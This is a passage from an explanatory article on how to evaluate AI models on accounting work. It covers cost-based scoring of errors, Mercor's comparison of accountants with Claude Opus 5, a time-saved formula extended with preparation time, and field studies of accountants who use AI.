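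Theodoro and Theodoro score their agents in Brazilian reais (R$) instead. An agent audits a simulated company's tax year, and its loss is:

loss = expected cost of each error missed + R$250 × number of false findings

The R$250 is the cost of the time a professional would waste on a false alarm. The cost of a missed error depends on the type of error and is based on Brazilian law. For an unrecorded invoice, the cost has two parts. The first is a fine of 5% of the invoice's value, capped at 1% of the company's annual revenue. The second is the amount at stake plus a 75% penalty, multiplied by the probability that the tax authority takes action.

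The paper's introduction contrasts an auditor who misses R$40,000 of unrecorded revenue with one who reports 53 errors that don't exist. If the amount at stake is R$40,000 and revenue is large enough that the cap doesn't matter, the formula gives the following costs for the two auditors.

| Probability of action | Missing the R$40,000 | 53 false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | R$5,500 | R$13,250 |
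| 15% | R$12,500 | R$13,250 |
| 40% | R$30,000 | R$13,250 |

At 15%, for example, the missed revenue costs (0.05 × 40,000) + (0.15 × 1.75 × 40,000), or R$12,500. The auditor who misses the revenue does less damage than the other auditor if enforcement is weak and far more if it is strong, but the two always get the same pass-or-fail score.

The study also compared agents with ordinary software that applies fixed rules. On clean scans, the best set of rules had an average loss of R$108 per company, against R$5,699 for the best agent. On noisy scans the losses were closer, at R$4,937 for the rules and R$5,986 for the agent. The team that planted the errors also wrote the rules, which may have given the rules an advantage. The rules were also brittle. When the team changed the date format on delivery stamps, the rules missed all 15 errors that depended on it, while an agent found all 15.

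Whether adding an agent to the rules is worthwhile depends on how much a false alarm costs. In a set of 60 simulated companies, adding the agent produced 9 more correct findings and 123 more false alarms. It lowered the average loss by R$679 per company, or about R$40,700 in total, although that difference could be due to chance. At R$250 each, the extra false alarms cost R$30,750, so the agent must have saved about R$71,500 before that cost. If checking a false alarm costs more than R$581 (R$71,500 divided by 123), the company is better off without the agent.

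The average also depended on a few large savings. The combination cost more in 45 of the 54 companies where the results differed. Theodoro and Theodoro treat this part of the study as exploratory because one of its planned checks failed, but the same arithmetic would apply to any tool that raises alarms.

Pricing errors also has weaknesses. Nobody knows the true probability of an audit, and the paper describes its estimate as a judgement. One very large error can outweigh a hundred small ones, so the results vary more between sets of tasks. Some damage is also hard to price, such as the harm from sending an employee's salary details to the wrong person.

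A test's author should publish the type and amount of every error alongside the total, so that a company can apply its own costs. An author who can't estimate costs can still mark a few criteria as essential. For the law firm's invoice, a model should fail if it approves payment to the unverified bank account, even if it codes every line correctly.

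## Comparing the result with accountants and with their jobs

When a model meets 56% of the criteria on a test, we can't tell whether an accountant would have done better unless accountants try the same tasks. Mercor ran this comparison with simplified versions of its month-end tasks, and the model did much better. But the accountants worked in conditions they would rarely face in a job, which probably explains part of the gap.

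### Twelve accountants and four month-end tasks

For the study, which Barton published in October 2026, Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. In each of four month-end scenarios, they had to search a company's files for the right figures, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts at the same tasks.

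| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% every time |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

GPT-4o scored close to zero on these tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the average accountant.

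The cost ratio of 49 to 1 partly reflects the difference in scores. It compares the cost per criterion met, with accountants' time priced at the US median wage, so a low score raises the cost even if the work takes no longer. If the accountants had met every criterion in the same time, each criterion would have cost about $3.83 (37% of $10.35), and the ratio would have been about 18 to 1. Claude's cost of $0.21 per criterion also excludes the cost of having someone check its work.

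Twenty perfect attempts are strong evidence that Opus 5 can do these four tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can do others, because repeating the same tasks reveals little about different ones.

Barton designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants, but Claude's perfect score made that impossible. An accountant working with Claude could do no better than hand in its answer, so a rise from 37% to 100% might have shown only that people can copy. Researchers need tasks on which both accountants and the model make mistakes to find out whether they work well together. If an accountant gets 60% of figures right, a model gets 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right 88% of the time. An accountant who always accepted the model's figure would score 70%, while one who always recognised which figure was right would score 88%. A study could measure the accountant's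 judgement within that range.

### How traps for models lower people's scores

The people who wrote the tasks had expected scores about as low as the participants' average of 37%. They predicted 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. Barton calls the participants junior, although some people would call a licensed accountant with five years' experience mid-level.

The predictions were low because Mercor had originally designed the tasks to make models fail. The writers added realistic requirements that were hard to spot and built on one another, so overlooking one number could lose most of the points. In the late legal bill example, an accountant who applies the outdated $20,000 threshold leaves out the $14,200 accrual, which also makes total accruals, March expenses, accounts payable and the month's profit wrong. The accountant would fail five criteria on a rubric with one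 for each figure, although a manager would see a single mistake that takes ten minutes to fix.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task asks for five figures, each with its own trap, and a worker avoids each trap with probability p. If the figures are unrelated, the expected score is p. If each figure also depends on all the earlier ones, the expected score is:

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) ÷ 5

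| Chance of avoiding each trap | Score if the figures are unrelated | Score if each depends on the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% |

Someone who avoids 70% of the traps would score about the same as Mercor's accountants. The numbers are invented and the real tasks are surely less neat, but a chain like this doubles the gap between a worker who avoids 70% of the traps and one who avoids 99%, from 29 points to 58. One of the task authors told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

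Other accountants did far better on the harder, unsimplified tasks. The independent experts who tested the answer key for Benchek and colleagues matched it on 19 of 20. They may have had more experience, more time or more practice with this kind of test. Tasks like these have no single human score, so anyone who publishes a human score should report who the people were, how long they had and what they could consult, just as a model's score should be reported with its harness and budget.

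Barton expects the problem to grow, because some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. Barton sees this as natural, since cars are useful for travelling at 60 miles an hour even though nobody asks people to run that fast. That is a good reason to build such tests, but the difficulty of the tasks makes a comparison with one accountant less informative. If a company would normally give the work to a team, the AI's score should be compared with a team's score.

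### What accountants lose when a test removes their job

Supplying files and instructions mostly helped models in the tests in earlier sections, but it can put people at a disadvantage when it replaces what they would normally rely on at work. Barton acknowledges that the tasks were harder because the accountants had no coworkers to ask and no accumulated knowledge of the company.

An accountant who closes the same company's books every month would have prepared February's legal accrual herself. She would remember when the threshold dropped to $5,000, because she had to redo a schedule that month. She would start from her February spreadsheet and ask a colleague if something looked odd. In a test, she has an hour or two to learn the company, its policies and the way it files documents from a folder of unfamiliar files.

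A model often starts a job without knowing its history, because it remembers nothing from earlier months unless its harness keeps notes. It can also read dozens of files in a few minutes. Removing the job's history therefore probably lowers an experienced employee's performance more than the model's.

How much more is unknown, because Mercor's study had no group of accountants who knew the company. A test's author could measure the effect by having accountants close January and February for the simulated company before testing them on March. The model should get the same chance, keeping its files and notes from the earlier months. The results might look like these invented ones:

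| | New to the company | After closing two earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 40% | 65% |
| Model | 55% | 60% |

The model did better than the accountants on the test but fell short of what their jobs require. The comparison with accountants is relevant to a company choosing between a model and a temporary worker, while the comparison with their jobs is relevant to one thinking of replacing a long-serving employee.

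Familiarity can also do harm, when an employee repeats an old mistake out of habit. Running both conditions would show which effect is larger.

Even a fair comparison would cover only part of the job. Barton lists client communication, asking the right questions and building tacit knowledge among the skills the study didn't measure, and expects them to matter more as models take over structured work. The gap is wider across the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to a standard list of 18,797 tasks that American workers do, and finds that they cover only 924, or about 5%. The map counts only public agent benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, so the true coverage is somewhat higher.

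### One model, 100% and 54.5%

Claude Opus 5 made no mistakes in Barton's study, but in September 2026 it scored 54.5% (±3.9 points) on the full APEX-Accounting benchmark, according to Mercor. The model was the same, although its settings may have differed, so the gap probably comes from the tasks or the grading.

The four tasks in the study were medium-length and well defined. Tasks in the full benchmark come with a short request and no list of files. Some also require the model to explain what is wrong with the accounts, as in the Whitfield case, whereas a table of results mostly needs correct figures. With only four tasks, Mercor could by chance have chosen ones that suit Opus 5.

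The published figures can't show how much each difference contributes. Running Opus 5 on the original versions of the same four tasks would remove the effect of Mercor's choice of tasks. Scoring both versions on only the criteria they share would then remove most of the effect of the grading, leaving the effect of the simplification.

The 12 accountants never took the full benchmark, so subtracting their 37% from Opus 5's 54.5% also doesn't show that the model leads by 17.5 points on it. For the same reason, a model's score isn't the share of a professional's work it can do. Kern and colleagues wrote in July that the best models complete "just over half of the work that a professional would", based on a top score of 56.4%. That would be true only if a professional met every criterion, and Mercor's own accountants later fell far short of that on easier tasks.

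### Turning a win rate into time saved

A company also wants to know how much time a model would save. In GDPval, where graders compare a model's work with a professional's, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for an expert who gives the task to a model, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the expert's time to review its work, and H is the expert's time to do the task alone. The win rate, w, is how often graders preferred the model's work. On the published tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time was:

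4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts did, but the overall speed-up is only 1.12 (404 divided by 360) because an expert needs nearly two hours to check each result and has to redo 61% of them.

Trying the model first saves time only if its win rate, w, is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so an expert who tried it first would have taken longer than one who didn't use it.

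The expert could also ask the model to try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, repeating until one was good enough would take (M + R) ÷ w, or about 291 minutes with GPT-5, for a speed-up of 1.39. The actual speed-up may be lower, since models often repeat their mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it may also be higher, because the expert would improve the prompt and review later attempts faster.

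The result depends heavily on what counts as good enough. Other experts rated GPT-5's losing work and most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the work in those categories, the share to redo would fall from 61% to about 18%, and the speed-up would rise to about 2.2. But about 3% of the losing work was catastrophic, or roughly one in every 55 pieces that GPT-5 produced. The formula gives no extra weight to a catastrophic failure that the reviewer misses.

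It also assumes that the reviewer recognises bad work. Accountants who score 37% on a set of traps when working alone may not notice when a model has fallen into one.

The speed-up of 1.12 may also be too high, because it is calculated by multiplying the average failure rate by the average time, and the model failed more often on longer tasks. Its win rates were highest on tasks that take under two hours. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model wins 60% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 18%. The average time is still 404 minutes and the average win rate is still 39%, but redoing the failures takes an average of 310 minutes per task instead of 246, and the expert loses time by using the model.

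### Adding the time spent gathering context

The formula starts once the prompt and files are ready. In an office, somebody has to prepare them. Patwardhan and colleagues have no term for this, but it is easy to add one. Let G be the extra time a person spends collecting files and writing down background for the model, beyond what they would need for doing the work themselves:

expected time = G + M + R + (1 − w) × H

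The saving disappears when G reaches w × H − M − R. For GPT-5, this happens at 44 minutes, or about 11% of the expert's 404 minutes. An expert who spends an hour finding documents for the model and explaining the company's practices would have saved time by doing the task alone.

The next table repeats the calculation with higher win rates, leaving the times for GPT-5 and the reviewer unchanged. GPT-5.2's rate is from December 2025 and counts ties as successes. Current models would probably do better, but the newer leaderboard's Elo ratings can't be used in the formula, so the 90% win rate is an assumption.

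| Win rate | Speed-up without G | Value of G that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 44 minutes (11% of H) |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 1.75 | 173 minutes (43%) |
| 90% (assumed) | 2.63 | 250 minutes (62%) |
| 100% | 3.56 | 291 minutes (72%) |

With a win rate of 70.9%, an expert can spend almost three hours preparing the task before using the model stops saving time. Even a perfect model would be only about three and a half times as fast, because reviewing its work still takes time.

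Short tasks leave much less time to spend on preparation. Suppose a bookkeeper needs 40 minutes to do an accrual, while the model takes 5 minutes and the bookkeeper needs 10 to review its version. At a 90% win rate, using the model saves 21 minutes on average. Exporting the ledger, finding the current policy and writing the prompt could easily take that long. But the accrual recurs every month, and the bookkeeper could reuse most of the preparation.

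Preparation can also save time overall by raising the win rate. With H at 404 minutes, spending half an hour on a better brief saves time if it raises w by more than 30 ÷ 404, or about 7.4 percentage points. OpenAI's experiment with shortened prompts suggests that a better brief may raise w.

G leaves out the searching that the expert would have to do anyway. If finding the documents takes two hours with or without a model, the minutes saved don't change, but the speed-up with GPT-5 falls from 1.12 to 1.09, because the whole task takes 524 minutes without the model and 480 with it. If the model can search the company's drive by itself, G could be negative. A test that attaches the files can't measure that benefit.

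### Accountants who use AI at work

To study accountants who already use AI, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. They worked with a company that sells AI-based accounting software. About 10% of those surveyed used AI daily, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

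Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and logged more billable hours than those who did not, CFO Dive reports. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes figures showing that extensive users also spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry. Accountants closed the books 7.5 days sooner with AI, a reduction of roughly a third from the 21.6 or so days they took without it.

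The time saved on data entry can't explain most of the extra clients. Freeing 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week leaves room for about 10% more clients at the same time per client, and the accountants spent some of those hours on communication and quality checks. AI may have sped up their other work too, but accountants with many clients may also be the most likely to buy such software. In their trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), the researchers acknowledge that the firms in their data chose to use AI, and they planned an experiment that would assign it at random. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is evidence that AI helps with that task, but it doesn't confirm the 55% figure.

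The evidence on quality is also mixed. Firms with AI used 12% more accounts in their ledgers. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. The extra detail helps a manager only if each entry goes to the right account, which the number of accounts doesn't measure.

Choi and Xie had these results by June 2025. They ran their surveys in November 2024 and March 2025, around the time the first model outscored the average accountant on Barton's tasks. So AI seems to have been useful to accountants before it could beat them on a test. It could save them time on sorting transactions without outscoring them on a whole month-end task.

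It also worked with the firms' own transactions, so nobody had to select files and write a brief for each one. Choi told Murray that an accountant has to pull information, connect bank transactions and track vendors for every client, and that AI helps with this setup. If so, some of the time saved was time accountants would have spent gathering information.

With each additional standard deviation of experience, accountants used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. This fits the results on APEX-Accounting, where schedules and accruals were the hardest category. Either accountants learn with experience where the software is weak, or senior staff prefer to do the harder work themselves.

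Reviewing worked less well than the formula assumes. The software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion, and senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Junior staff were more likely to accept low-confidence suggestions. A quick review by a junior employee lowers R in the formula but may let errors through.

### How companies supply context

In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found that businesses using Claude inside their own software tended to supply long inputs for complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that the need for such inputs could hold back companies whose information is scattered or not yet digital, and that they might have to reorganise and invest in better records before AI could help much.

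This is consistent with context being hard to gather, but the evidence is indirect, because complex tasks would need long inputs even if the information were easy to find. The data also come only from companies that managed to supply the information, so they would leave out a firm that gave up because half its rules were known only to one manager.

The way people use Claude has also changed since then. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that sessions increasingly consist of long-running agent tasks. An agent with access to a company's drive can look for the files itself, but people still have to grant access and write down what isn't on the drive, such as a discount agreed by telephone.

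That kind of preparation is done once, so the added term has to spread the time it takes over many tasks. If a company spends 200 hours digitising contracts and recording its accounting habits, and this saves half an hour on each task, it recovers the time after 400 tasks. A large accounts department might do that many within weeks, but a small charity might never reach that number. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This suggests many of the costs, and perhaps the benefits, arise outside the individual tasks that benchmarks measure.

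As workers spend less time gathering information, they can end up spending more time reviewing the AI's work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that reading everything their Claude agents produce would take even non-technical employees half the working week. The staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies, but any business that hands over enough work to AI will face the same choice between reading everything and accepting that some errors will go unchecked.

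Failures in real use also lower the expected benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes the company's first systematic look at how often Claude succeeds, based on two million conversations and transcripts from November 2025. Claude succeeded less often as the work became more complex, and Anthropic roughly halved its productivity forecast.

### Measuring the time and the errors together

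Studies of real use can include work that a benchmark leaves out, such as searching for documents, asking colleagues questions, reviewing entries and correcting them a month later. They can also show whether staff use the time saved for anything valuable. But they rarely have an answer key. If an accountant and a model both book $14,200 because neither had information about the discount, the month still closes quickly and the ledger looks fine. A benchmark can reveal that error because it includes the right answer. Researchers can also run a benchmark on a new model within days, whereas Choi and Xie's evidence on accountants in 2024 and 2025 appeared in a journal in 2026.

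An accounting firm could collect both kinds of evidence from its own work. Each month, it could randomly choose which clients' books staff close with AI, and ask staff to record the minutes they spend gathering files, reviewing and correcting. Choosing at random would keep the comparison from being skewed if busy accountants are the ones who adopt AI. An independent accountant with access to the same colleagues and clients could redo a sample of the accounts from both groups without knowing which had used AI. The firm would learn how many errors each method leaves in the books, and could put its own figures for G and R into the formula.
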